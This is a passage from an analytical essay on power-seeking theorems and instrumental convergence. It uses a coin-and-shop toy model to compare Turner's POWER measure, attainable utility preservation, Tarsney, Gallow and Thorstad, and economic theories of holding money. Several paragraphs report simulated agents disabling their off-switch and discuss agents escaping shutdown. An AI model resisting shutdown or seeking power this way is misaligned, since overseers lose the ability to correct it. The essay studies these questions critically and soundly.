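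Indirect utility describes a consumer with known preferences, while POWER averages over many possible goals. The average of all those staircases is the smooth curve (b + 1)/(b + 2), which describes how useful a balance is to an agent whose goal an observer doesn't know, or to one that doesn't yet know what it will want. The second interpretation has a long history in economics. *Closure operators* (2022) credits David Kreps with the idea, in 1979, that people may prefer flexible menus because they are unsure what they will eventually choose.

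A drawback of averaging is that it requires a common scale for different goals. Economists usually treat utility as a ranking, so they can change the numbers without changing any choice, as long as the order stays the same. Levin and Milgrom give an example in which such a change reduces the marginal utility of wealth at one point from a positive number to zero. POWER is equally sensitive to the choice of scale. If every reward in the shop is replaced by its cube, each agent still buys the same good, but POWER with no coins, one coin and two coins becomes 1/4, 2/5 and 1/2. More coins still never lower POWER, but exactly how much a coin adds depends on the scale and the distribution that the modeller chose.

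### Penalising changes in attainable utility

A designer can use attainable utilities to restrain an agent, rather than averaging them to measure power. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the design that led Turner to study power, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve each of a list of auxiliary goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the problem that designers may specify the wrong reward function, and that by the time they correct it, the agent may have broken something the right goal required. The auxiliary goals stand in for the right goal, which need not be among them.

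Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value, under auxiliary goal i, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is the sum over all auxiliary goals

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

Here R is the reward for the agent's actual task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SCALE(s) can be the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

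To apply this to the shop, suppose the agent can also wait at the counter without reward, γ is close to 1, and many auxiliary goals assign random rewards to the goods. A stranger offers a second coin to an agent that has one, and withdraws the offer if the agent does nothing. Accepting the coin raises the average best reward from 2/3 to 3/4. The penalty is λ times this change of 1/12, divided by the scale of 2/3, which gives λ/8.

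Suppose instead that the agent spends its only coin on bread. For half of the auxiliary goals, it would have preferred the water. The average reward within reach drops from 2/3 to 1/2, and the penalty is λ/4. Taking the free water carries the same penalty because the agent then loses access to the bread, so the penalty here is for making an irreversible choice, not for spending money. A fee that takes the agent from two coins to one, while the agent stays at the counter, carries a penalty of λ/9.

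Turner and colleagues penalise gains in attainable utility as well as losses because the designers must remain able to correct the agent, even though they would presumably be glad if it became better at the right goal. An agent due for shutdown can raise its attainable utility on almost every auxiliary goal by escaping, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In a small simulated test, agents under that weaker penalty disabled their off-switch, while agents under the full method with forward planning did not. A loss-only penalty would also not discourage the agent in the shop from accumulating coins.

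The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step. An agent therefore incurs no penalty for accepting a coin that would arrive if it did nothing, such as interest on a deposit, but would incur one for refusing it. Turner and colleagues also tried comparing each action with a world in which the agent had never acted. Under that rule, agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected their reward and then put the vase back so that it would break. By the same logic, an agent would have a reason to throw away a coin it had earned.

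A one-step comparison misses some gains. If the stranger's offer stays open, doing nothing now loses almost no attainable value under any auxiliary goal, because the agent could accept on the next step. The penalty for accepting nearly disappears. Turner and colleagues found the same flaw with the off-switch. With staying on as the single auxiliary goal, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount rate in their experiments. They fix this by simulating a period of inactivity after each alternative and comparing the results.

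AUP's penalty reflects a change in money only if the auxiliary goals involve something that money can buy. Five random goals were enough in the small simulated worlds, but none of those worlds contained trade. If every auxiliary goal were about keeping the floor clean, AUP would not penalise gaining a coin unless the agent could spend it on something useful for cleaning, such as a broom. The penalty also covers only what the agent itself can achieve, a limitation that Filan pointed out on AXRP. If the agent takes a coin from another customer's purse, the penalty includes the agent's gain but not the customer's loss.

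*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the penalty easier to tune. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ as the agent operates, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Turner told AXRP that he had become less hopeful about using AUP on very capable systems, partly because competition would pressure firms to allow their agents a little more impact than is safe.

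### What the shop takes for granted

Every result about the balance so far assumes fixed prices, so b coins buy the same goods whoever else is shopping. Levin and Milgrom state this assumption for consumer theory and note that it rules out bargaining and looking for a better price. They also assume that buyers know what they are getting, which excludes a customer who treats a high price as a sign of quality.

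The example also assumes that the shopkeeper always accepts coins. If the shopkeeper never accepted them, POWER would be 1/2 at every balance, because only the water would be available.

Money adds to attainable value only if the goods it would buy exist. Wolitzky lists the absence of supply constraints as an implicit assumption of the standard model. If only water and bread are in stock, POWER reaches 2/3 with the first coin, and more coins do not raise it. Wolitzky also quotes the economist Gérard Debreu, who defined a commodity by its physical properties and by when and where it is available. By that definition, bread in another town next week is a separate good, and having coins today does not ensure that anyone will bake it.

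Finally, nobody takes the coins before the agent spends them. Suppose a thief ignores customers with two coins but robs those with eight half the time, taking everything before they reach the counter. The customer with two coins has POWER 0.75. The customer with eight has 0.9 if not robbed and 0.5 if robbed, which averages 0.7, so that customer would be better off with two coins.

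## Whether most goals favour acquiring more money

In the shop, a customer who starts with more coins is at least as well off whatever they want, as long as prices don't change and nobody robs them. That doesn't mean they should try to earn more. Gallow distinguishes between resources being valuable to have and being rational to pursue, using money as his example. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get and he might fail.

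### New goods against goods already within reach

Suppose the agent at the counter may earn coins before it buys, and the end state still records only which good it holds. With b coins, it can already end up with any of b + 1 goods. Earning k more coins lets it choose from k more goods. We can compare these two sets of goods using Theorem 6.13, which concerns where farsighted agents end up.

Let M be the goods the agent can already afford and L the new ones. If k is at least b + 1, L contains a copy of M, so for most goals the agent ends up with a new good, which it can get only by earning money. If k is smaller, M contains a copy of L plus at least one more element, and by the theorem most goals favour the goods the agent can already buy. So most goals favour earning money only if it lets the agent reach at least as many new end states as it can reach already.

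When all the rewards differ, each good is the best one in an equal share of the relabellings. The share of goals that need the extra money is therefore

k/(b + 1 + k)

For an agent with one coin, this means that the next coin helps 1/3 of goals, as already calculated, and seven more coins help 7/9. The next coin raises POWER only because that minority of goals gain from it, as with the detour through the camp.

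For an agent with no money, being able to reach one coin is enough to split the goals evenly. This case most resembles shutdown because the agent has only one end state open to it. An even split requires the number of affordable goods to double, so an agent with one coin must be able to reach three, an agent with three must reach seven, and an agent with seven must reach fifteen.

So far, earning a coin has not reduced the agent's reward. An agent with γ equal to 1 can earn a coin it doesn't need and still get the full reward for buying the water, so for goals that don't need the coin, earning it is neither better nor worse than not earning it. If earning the coin reduced the reward at all, not earning it would be better for those goals.

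Suppose that earning one coin takes a step without reward. The newly affordable good has reward X, but the agent receives it one step late, so it is worth γX compared with a good the agent could take now. Earning is the better choice only if all b + 1 of the present goods have rewards below γX. With uniform random rewards, this has probability (γX)^(b+1) for a given X, and averaging over X gives

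γ^(b+1)/(b + 2)

With γ at 0.9, an agent with no coins has reason to earn the coin under 45% of goals. This falls to 27% for an agent with one coin and about 4% for an agent with eight. Raising γ increases these percentages, but never above 1/(b + 2), which is less than half for any agent that already has a coin.

The share is higher when a larger sum arrives all at once. If an agent with one coin can gain seven more in a single unrewarded step, the share is γ² × 7/9, or 0.63. If each coin takes a separate step, the agent gets the more expensive goods later and the share falls to about 0.43. It stays below 0.44 no matter how many more expensive goods are added to the shop, because the agent would have to wait too long for them. Whether most goals favour getting rich depends on how quickly the agent can earn, as well as on what the money buys.

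### Longer menus and better odds

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks similar questions about decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events where every path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy the agent can adopt from a given point in the tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney measures power by comparing the sets of lotteries available at different points.

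Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, but an observer doesn't know what they want. A "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that meets some weak conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not change how probable a utility function is, every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability, and complete indifference among outcomes must have zero probability. When options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. Tarsney calls a kind of power strictly convergent if a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more of that power than the position with less. It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the position with more power with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

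Under the relation he calls inclusion, one position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries contains the other's set and at least one more lottery. In Proposition 1, he states that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. As with budget sets, the larger set is never worse, and for each added lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller set. Slightly changing such a function preserves the ranking, so these functions have positive probability.

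Money gives an agent power by inclusion when it adds goods to the agent's menu. A random agent offered a free second coin has a 1/3 chance of liking cake best, in which case it takes the coin. Otherwise it is indifferent and takes the coin half the time. The total probability of taking the coin is 2/3, but half of that comes from breaking ties. If taking the coin lowers the agent's utility even slightly, the indifferent agents all decline and the probability falls to 1/3 or less. For an agent with eight coins, the same small loss lowers the probability of taking a ninth from 11/20 to 1/10. Proposition 1 is therefore a result about free money, and we can infer much less from it about money that an agent has to earn.

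Adding options to a menu can have drawbacks even when the options are free. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes more deliberation and that having more options than others may cause resentment. A modeller can include these drawbacks in the outcomes, but then the richer agent's set of lotteries no longer contains the poorer agent's.

Tarsney's second relation, interiority, is more demanding. Every lottery available in the weaker position must lie strictly inside the set available in the stronger one. The agent in the stronger position can then start from any of those lotteries and move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Power in this sense is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2). Unless the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, the stronger position lets it improve on the weaker position's best lottery by shifting some probability from a worse outcome to a better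 one.

Money would give this kind of power if it raised the chance of success at any goal. Suppose an agent orders water, bread or cake by courier. A cheap courier brings what was ordered half the time and each of the other goods a quarter of the time. One more coin pays for a courier who brings what was ordered four times in five and each of the others one time in ten. The coin then raises expected utility by 0.45 times the gap between the agent's favourite good and the average of the three. This gap is zero only if the agent doesn't care which good arrives, so any agent with a preference wants the coin.

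Such an agent will also accept some risk to get the coin. If it values the three goods at 1, 0.5 and 0, the better courier raises its expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85. It would therefore accept up to about a 26% chance of ending with its least favourite good in return for the better courier the rest of the time. Tarsney stresses this willingness to take risks, which under interiority extends to almost every agent if the risk is small enough. Under inclusion, an agent that wanted only water would accept no risk for a second coin.

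The original shop never satisfies interiority. A customer who likes bread best can buy it for certain with one coin, so more money can't improve the outcome. Interiority also fails if goals can concern something that money doesn't influence. Suppose the end state records tomorrow's weather as well as the good. No courier can change the odds of rain, so an agent that cares only about rain gains nothing from the coin.

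Tarsney lists money, energy and computing power as resources that might satisfy interiority, but he calls the connection tenuous because assuming that generic resources help with any end is a considerable idealisation. He also notes that real agents rarely if ever choose between positions ranked by either relation, because most choices give up some possibilities to gain others. Earning money, for example, usually takes time that the agent could have used for something else.

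Tarsney uses trade-offs like this to prove the result mentioned earlier, that no convergent goal ranks all positions (Proposition 5). The proof compares two kinds of control. With three goods, for example, an agent in one position can rule out a good and receive each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the other position, it can raise the probability of one good to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest.

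An agent might have to choose between ruling out one of three goods and raising the odds of getting one of them. If it likes two of the goods equally and dislikes the third, it is certain to get one it likes by ruling out the third, but has only a four-in-five chance if it raises the odds of a favourite. If it wants only one good, it has a one-in-two chance of getting it by ruling out another, and a three-in-five chance by raising the odds of the one it wants. Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all agents to be of the first kind, or nearly all to be of the second, so an observer who doesn't know which kind is common can't predict the choice. Similarly, the money from a job might improve an agent's chance of getting what it most wants, while the job takes away the free time it needs to avoid what it most dislikes.

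Tarsney expects his results to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent finds absolute power at least as good as any other position, and may run large risks for it if the alternative is having very little control. A customer who can afford everything in a shop has absolute power, but only over what they take home. In a world of many competing agents, like the present one, even the most powerful individuals have no prospect of absolute power over events. Seeking power in such a world is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents there will behave. An agent would most need money in this kind of world, because money is useful for dealing with others.

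### Random desires

Gallow also studies agents whose desires are unknown, but his possible worlds include the act an agent chose as well as the good it ends up with, and its desires may concern both. He argues that real choices are like this. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π may prefer not to interrupt its calculations, even for something useful. Gallow assumes that no world is expected to satisfy the agent's desires better than any other. He also assumes that satisfaction in each world is as likely to exceed the average by a given amount as to fall short by it, and that satisfaction in one world is independent of satisfaction in any other.

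According to Gallow's Proposition 3, under these assumptions, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one act as another in any one-off choice. Instrumental rationality alone does not make an agent more likely to accept a coin than to refuse it, because the agent may care about having accepted or refused as much as about anything else.

With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be best. In Proposition 4, Gallow assumes that strengths of desire are normally distributed and finds that an agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act whose result is certain can be very good or very bad for a given goal. The good and bad results of an act with many possible results tend to average out, so it is less often the best option.

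Suppose an agent can buy water, buy bread or invest its coin in a venture with two equally likely results. The venture is best for about 30% of goals, compared with 35% for each purchase. As the number of possible results grows, the venture's share falls towards 25%, the lower bound that Gallow's Proposition 5 gives for any act in a choice among three. This is a small bias against risky ways of making money.

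When an agent makes a series of choices, a bias appears that could favour money. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. Waiting is likely to be better, because the agent compares one prize with the best of all the later ones. The same reasoning applies to an agent with one coin that can buy now or earn another coin first. If it buys now, it can get water or bread. If it earns first, it can get water, bread or cake. The same item bought later counts as a different outcome, so there are five outcomes in all. If the agent's desires for these outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, earning first is better with probability 3/5.

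The chance that an agent takes or earns one more coin therefore depends heavily on what its goals may concern and on what the coin costs:

| What goals concern and what the coin costs | Agent with one coin | Agent with eight coins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final good; the coin is free and the agent breaks ties at random | 2/3 | 11/20 |
| Only the final good; the coin has a negligible cost | 1/3 | 1/10 |
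| Only the final good; the coin takes one unrewarded step, with γ at 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| The final good and whether the agent earned a coin first | 3/5 | 10/19 |

The majority in the last row depends on the assumption that an agent is as likely to enjoy earning as to dislike it. If most agents dislike earning, the figures move back towards those in the rows above.

Gallow warns against reading too much into a bias towards choices that may lead to further choices, which is different from a bias towards protecting those options. Suppose an agent can either stay alive for certain, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A random agent tends to play because playing can lead to more choices. It would likewise tend to keep gambling if it were staking all its money instead of its life.

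Gallow also objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is bound to be useful, but so is a free birthday candle. Tarsney replies that his propositions are elementary but not empty, because they imply that agents may accept costs or risks to gain power, and they lend some support to more specific claims about survival and information. This is a fair reply where interiority holds, since almost every agent would then give something up for power. Where money only adds goods to a menu, many agents would give up nothing for it, so Gallow's objection mostly stands.

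Gallow also notes that an agent can be more likely to choose one option than any of the alternatives without being likely to choose it. Tarsney answers that a precise probability may not matter when the stakes are high enough. He writes that an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This argument concerns how much risk to tolerate, and it doesn't raise the probability that a given agent would want to earn money.

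### From counts to agents

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his goals. But he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, few will commit serious crimes for money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI would be catastrophic depends on agents pursuing power to an extreme degree, and Thorstad finds no proof in the theorems that they would.

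The shop model illustrates the point roughly. Suppose an agent with one coin can get a second only by giving up a fixed amount c of reward at every later step. The cake is worth that sacrifice for a fraction (1 − c)³/3 of goals, which is 1/3 when c is negligible, about 1/4 when c is 0.1 and about 1/24 when c is 0.5. The second coin adds the same amount of POWER in each case, but fewer goals justify the sacrifice as c rises.

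Defenders can answer that scruples are preferences too, and that an unknown agent may not share Thorstad's. Tarsney considers agents that care about their own acts as well as the results. He suggests that if we know nothing about such an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. With such preferences, the agent would not be guaranteed to seek power, but it might still be more likely than not to do so. This answer assumes that we know nothing about the agent, though. If we know that it grew up among people, or learned from their writing, we have some reason to think it more likely to dislike robbery than to like it.

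Thorstad's next objection concerns how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the dead end in the map of rooms, which represents shutdown, with a large network of states called Dreamland. Each state represents a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the visit distributions available there contain a copy of those available in either corridor, so Proposition 6.9 implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

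Thorstad sees two possible responses, each of which creates a problem for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could keep agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relies on that number.

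The same thing can happen with goods. Suppose the free water comes in ten bottles that differ only in their serial numbers, and the modeller gives each bottle its own end state. An agent with one coin can now reach eleven end states, and a second coin adds only the cake. The share of goals that favour getting the second coin falls from 1/3 to 1/12. If the bottles are identical again but the cake comes in ten flavours, the share rises to 10/12. Almost no customer cares about serial numbers, and flavours matter somewhat, but counting end states gives both differences equal weight.

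The problem is harder to avoid if customers can buy several items at once. Suppose a shop sells m kinds of goods at one coin each, and every possible basket is a separate end state. For an agent with b coins, one more coin helps m/(m + b + 1) of goals. With 100 kinds of goods and eight coins, that is more than nine goals in ten, compared with one in ten in the original shop. The larger baskets are real new options and should be counted, but the calculation also assumes that how much an agent wants eight loaves is unrelated to how much it wants nine.

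A defender's best reply is to accept that similar outcomes usually have similar rewards, and to replace the count with a distribution of goals that reflects this. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some relabellings may be more likely in practice than others. The result is then less general, because it depends on which distribution the modeller chooses. The reply does not affect the claim that more money is never worse to have in the shop, which holds however many bottles the modeller lists.

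Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about a particular agent by relabelling its goals. Suppose a customer values water at 0.9, bread at 0.5 and cake at 0.2. In two of the six ways to assign these values to the three goods, cake comes first and a second coin would help. But this customer wants water most, and what they would do if they had different tastes doesn't affect what they do.

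The relabellings might still matter if the customer could easily have had those other tastes. Thorstad doubts that this is generally true of values. It isn't mere luck that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he would have become a criminal. He expects the same of intelligent systems that can learn values, even from imperfect training.

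As partial evidence, he describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This suggests that it can recognise a moral objection to a badly specified goal, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real opportunities and something to gain.

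Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that if a good reward function has many bad relabellings, this shows at most that designers must use some judgment. Showing that they will struggle to find a good reward function requires a separate argument.

Turner and colleagues already allow for designers' efforts to specify a good goal. They can add that their theorems hold separately for each set of relabelled goals, so the results don't depend on a guess about which goals are common. But this helps to predict what one agent will do only if its goal could easily have been another goal in the same set.

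Tarsney, who defends a version of instrumental convergence, accepts a similar limit. He argues that a measure of power that ignores how a class of agents comes to have its utility functions will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what the agents choose. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to know whether customers will work for another coin would need to know something about what they tend to want and what else they could do with the time.

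## Why an agent would hold money instead of spending it

So far, an agent with coins has made its purchase as soon as it reached the counter. It knows what it wants and what everything costs, so it would gain nothing by waiting. People often keep money in reserve because they don't want to commit themselves yet, but keeping options open makes sense only if the agent itself is uncertain about something. A balance that scores well on POWER doesn't by itself give an agent this reason to save, because POWER reflects an observer's uncertainty about the agent.

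### Whose uncertainty

POWER is an average over many goals, but the agent always knows its own goal when it chooses. Coins add to POWER in the shop only for this reason, because extra options help only an agent that knows enough to choose among them. If an agent with eight coins had to choose before it knew its goal, it would get 1/2 on average instead of 9/10, because it would have no basis for picking one good over another. It would get the same 1/2 with no coins.

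Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish the observer's uncertainty from the agent's. An agent has "goal agnostic power" if an observer who doesn't know its goal would still expect it to succeed. It has "goal robust power" if it is well placed to achieve its actual goal, whatever happens along the way. In their example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down.

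Suppose the bus to the airport breaks down one time in ten and a taxi always arrives in time. A traveller who has kept the taxi fare is certain to catch the flight, while one who has spent it has a 90% chance. Keeping the fare is therefore worth a tenth of the value of catching the flight, and the traveller should spend it on lunch only if lunch is worth more than that. If the bus never broke down, the fare would add nothing to the traveller's chances. An observer who didn't know where the traveller was going might still think the fare very useful.

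An agent can also be uncertain about its own future tastes. Someone who has just moved to a city may know what a bicycle and a rail pass cost, and how well each would work, but not which they will prefer after a month. Keeping the money lets them find out before they buy. An agent that knows its goal and lives in a predictable world has neither of these reasons to wait, no matter how high its POWER is.

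### What waiting is worth

Suppose a farmer has one coin, which buys a packet of either barley or rye seed. The farmer will want only one of the two grains, with even odds, and will learn which at the next step. A crop planted now is worth 1 if it is the right grain and 0 otherwise. The right crop planted a step later is worth only γ, because it ripens later.

Buying now is a guess, worth 1/2 on average. By waiting, the farmer can be sure of picking the right seed, as long as the coin still buys a packet at the next step. If the chance of that is p, waiting is worth

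k = γ × p

and the option value, which is the gain from choosing later instead of now, is k − 1/2. With γ at 0.95 and p at 0.9, k is 0.855 and the option value is 0.355. If p is only 0.5, k is 0.475 and the farmer should buy now and guess. The arithmetic is the same if the uncertainty is about the world, for example if only one of the seeds will grow in the farmer's soil and a test will show which.

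Now suppose the farmer knows that they want barley, but a neighbour does not know this. Averaging over the two possible goals, the neighbour would calculate that a farmer with a coin can attain 0.855, and a farmer who has planted barley only 0.5. The coin would also have the higher average in a calculation of POWER. But this farmer gets 1 by planting barley now, and would get 0.145 less by keeping the coin. A farmer who is 90% sure of wanting barley should also plant it now, since 0.9 is more than 0.855, while one who is 80% sure should wait.

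Money preserves options only if useful information is still to come. Suppose the farmer gets only a hint at the next step, which is right with probability q. Waiting is then worth kq, so with k at 0.855 it is better than guessing now only if q is above about 0.58. If the hint is no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth 0.43, and the farmer has no reason to hold on to the money despite being just as uncertain as before.

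In *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984), Jones and Ostroy model decisions that an agent makes in sequence and relate the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive. They then use this idea in a simple model of the demand for money. They see the same concern for flexibility in holding liquid assets, which are easy to spend or sell, and in delaying an investment that can't be undone. Steven Goldman had already linked flexibility to holding money in *Flexibility and the Demand for Money* (1974).

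Purchases must also be costly to reverse. Suppose a farmer who has planted the wrong grain can always replace it at the next step, at a cost equal to a fraction c of the new crop's value. Planting now is then worth

1/2 + 1/2 × 0.95 × (1 − c)

If replacement is free, buying at once is worth 0.975 and waiting is worth 0.855, so the farmer should buy at once. Waiting is better only when c is above about a quarter. An agent that can return whatever it buys for a full refund can keep its options open without keeping any money.

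The coin also has to keep its purchasing power. With γ at 0.95, waiting beats a guess only if p is above about 0.53. A rise in the price of seed, a thief, or a seller who stops taking coins could lower p. Even a perfectly patient agent, with γ equal to 1, should guess now if p is below 1/2.

### Money and foresight

The British economist John Hicks reached a similar conclusion by asking what would happen to money if nobody were uncertain. In a 1933 paper, described in Leijonhufvud's *Hicks on Time and Money* (1984), Hicks pressed Frank Knight's point that people with perfect foresight would not want to hold cash. Economists' standard tools at the time applied strictly only to unchanging economies with perfect foresight, so economists had no firm basis for analysing money.

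Adding uncertainty about the world does not automatically give agents a reason to hold money. In the later model of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, agents don't know what will happen but can trade in advance for every date and contingency. They make all their decisions at the start, so they have nothing left to do later. Leijonhufvud writes that money can be forced into such a model only by an obvious artifice.

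The farmer could avoid holding money in the same way. Suppose a seed merchant agrees to take the coin today and deliver whichever packet the farmer asks for at the next step. The farmer then keeps the choice between barley and rye without keeping the coin, and no longer has to worry about the price. This works because the farmer can name the alternatives and one merchant sells both. If the farmer might later want a roof repair or a train ticket instead, keeping the coin might help, but the agreement would not.

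In *Value and Capital* (1939), Hicks considered several kinds of uncertainty and concluded that the most fundamental was people's uncertainty about their own intentions. They don't know exactly what they will want to buy or sell later, which limits how much they can usefully trade in advance. Leijonhufvud agrees. He scorns theorists who explain money by vague appeals to transaction costs, and holds that a model must give agents a reason to postpone decisions until they know more. In the farmer's case both uncertainty and transaction costs matter, since the option value comes from the news but disappears if replacing a crop is cheap enough.

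Leijonhufvud adds that Hicks did not explain in 1939 how people should act if they know they will misjudge their own wants. Hicks returned to the problem only 35 years later, in *The Crisis in Keynesian Economics*. The problem is hardest when people expect to learn something but can't list the possibilities or give them probabilities. Leijonhufvud, for example, expects to learn more each time he rereads Hicks but can't know what, so he keeps his assessment provisional. He thinks such decisions don't fit naturally into the usual methods for finding the best choice under constraints. The farmer's calculation and POWER both use those methods and start from a known set of possible goals.

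### Choosing a menu before choosing from it

Economists have tried to derive an agent's possible tastes from its choices instead of listing them beforehand. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers an agent that chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. He assumes that adding items never makes a menu worse, and he allows two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. An agent that was sure of its tastes would never strictly prefer the combined menu to both originals, because its favourite item on the combined menu would already be on one of them.

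Kreps needs one more condition, which concerns redundant items. If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, then adding them to a longer version of the same menu must make that no better either. For a finite set of items and a complete, consistent ranking of menus, he proves that these conditions hold exactly when some list of future tastes represents the ranking through the formula

V(A) = Σₛ max U(z, s)

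Here A is a menu, and the sum runs over the possible tastes s. For each taste, the agent takes the item z on the menu with the highest value U(z, s). For the farmer, let U be 1/2 for the grain that suits the taste and 0 for the other. A menu with only barley or only rye is then worth 1/2, and a menu with both is worth 1. Leaving aside delay and risk, holding a coin that can buy either grain is equivalent to having the menu with both.

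In the shop, POWER is also an average of maxima, with reward functions in place of tastes and affordable goods in place of a menu. But the modeller chooses the distribution of reward functions, and no agent has to care about the resulting POWER. Kreps starts from the agent's own ranking of menus and shows that the agent chooses as if it were computing V. An agent that strictly prefers the combined menu will therefore give something up to keep both options, so it has a motive for saving that POWER does not provide.

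Many different lists of tastes can represent the same ranking in Kreps's formula. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that the formula cannot separate an agent's possible tastes from the probabilities the agent assigns to them. A one-in-two chance of wanting rye with strength 1 contributes as much to V as a one-in-four chance of wanting it with strength 2, so someone who sees the farmer save a coin can't tell which is the reason. To recover the agent's beliefs from its behaviour, Sadowski lets the choice of menu depend on outside information.

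Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) makes the set of future tastes essentially unique by giving the agent a richer set of objects to choose from. It builds on Kreps's later reinterpretation of his own model, which applied it to contingencies that the agent does not foresee. The agent acts as if it had coherent beliefs about its possible future preferences. This partly meets Leijonhufvud's concern, because an observer can describe the agent without assuming that it has worked out the list of possibilities. It doesn't help the agent work out how much to save, because the observer infers the list from choices the agent has already made.

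Dekel and colleagues also drop the assumption that a longer menu is never worse, so their agents may prefer to commit themselves by limiting their later choices. A shopper trying to eat less cake may leave most of their money at home because they would rather not have the option of buying cake when they reach the bakery. A second coin can make this shopper worse off, even though it only adds to the budget set.

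Kreps's agent chooses from its menu once, whereas a saver can spend a coin today or keep it and face the same choice later. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's theory to such repeated choices, for an agent that is uncertain how much it will want to consume at each date. It represents the agent's preferences with Bellman equations, which give the value of a position now in terms of the value of the positions that can follow it. Attainable utility in an MDP satisfies the same type of equation.

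A small example shows the effect. Suppose bread always costs one coin, and how much the agent wants it changes at every step, as an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent has one coin and can spend it once. If W is the value of carrying the coin forward, then at the next step the agent will either buy bread worth x or carry the coin forward again, whichever is better. So

W = k × E[max(x, W)] = k × (1 + W²)/2

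With k at 0.855, W is about 0.56, so the agent should buy bread only when its desire for bread is above 0.56, and otherwise keep the coin. If its desire were always 1/2, the same as the average of its changing desire, carrying the coin forward would be worth at most 0.43, and it would buy at once. The agent has a reason to save here only because its desire for bread changes.

### Other ways to keep options open

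None of this yet explains why the reserve should be money, since a bond or a piece of land also stores value and often earns a return. Zeira (2004), in *Money and the Size of Transactions*, argues that people would still need money for small purchases because other assets are costly to trade. Suppose a bond earns 5% by the next step but costs half a coin to sell. The return covers the cost of selling only if the holder needs more than ten coins, so money is the better reserve for buying a loaf of bread. In Zeira's model, similar differences in cost lead consumers to use cash for smaller transactions and bank deposits for larger ones.

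This suggests that the size of a reserve should depend more on what an agent might need to buy at short notice than on how rich it is. Plessner and Reid (1980) derive a similar result in *The precautionary demand for money*, where the money that consumers hold depends on possible but uncertain opportunities to buy, and not on their total consumption or on how much bond yields vary. Telyukova and Visschers (2013) report that this precautionary demand is significant in the data, and that a business-cycle model accounts much better for the behaviour of money when individuals face uncertain needs for cash that they can't insure against. This evidence is about people with bills to pay, so an agent with different needs might hold much less.

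Sometimes a good that works in every case is better than a reserve. If the farmer can buy oats, which are worth 0.9 whichever grain they turn out to want, planting oats now is better than waiting, which is worth 0.855. A farmer with two coins could also buy both barley and rye and be certain of a crop worth 1. Waiting would yield 0.855 and leave a spare coin, so buying both is better if the spare coin is worth less than 0.145. With ten equally likely grains, however, a full set costs ten coins and a guess is worth only 0.1, while a single coin in reserve is still worth 0.855. Money has its greatest advantage over goods when an agent might want any of many things but will need only a few.

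Skills and equipment can also preserve options. Levinstein and Rushing mention a person who studies computer science to get a job in technology. The degree remains useful even if Netflix goes bankrupt or today's programming languages fall out of favour. A thief can't take it, and inflation doesn't reduce what its holder can do. But it takes years to acquire, and its holder can't spend part of it on something else. Whether a preparation is good also depends on the agent's goal and on what it can already do. Levinstein and Rushing note that money isn't especially useful to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and that a car is a more reliable way to get to work for someone who can drive.

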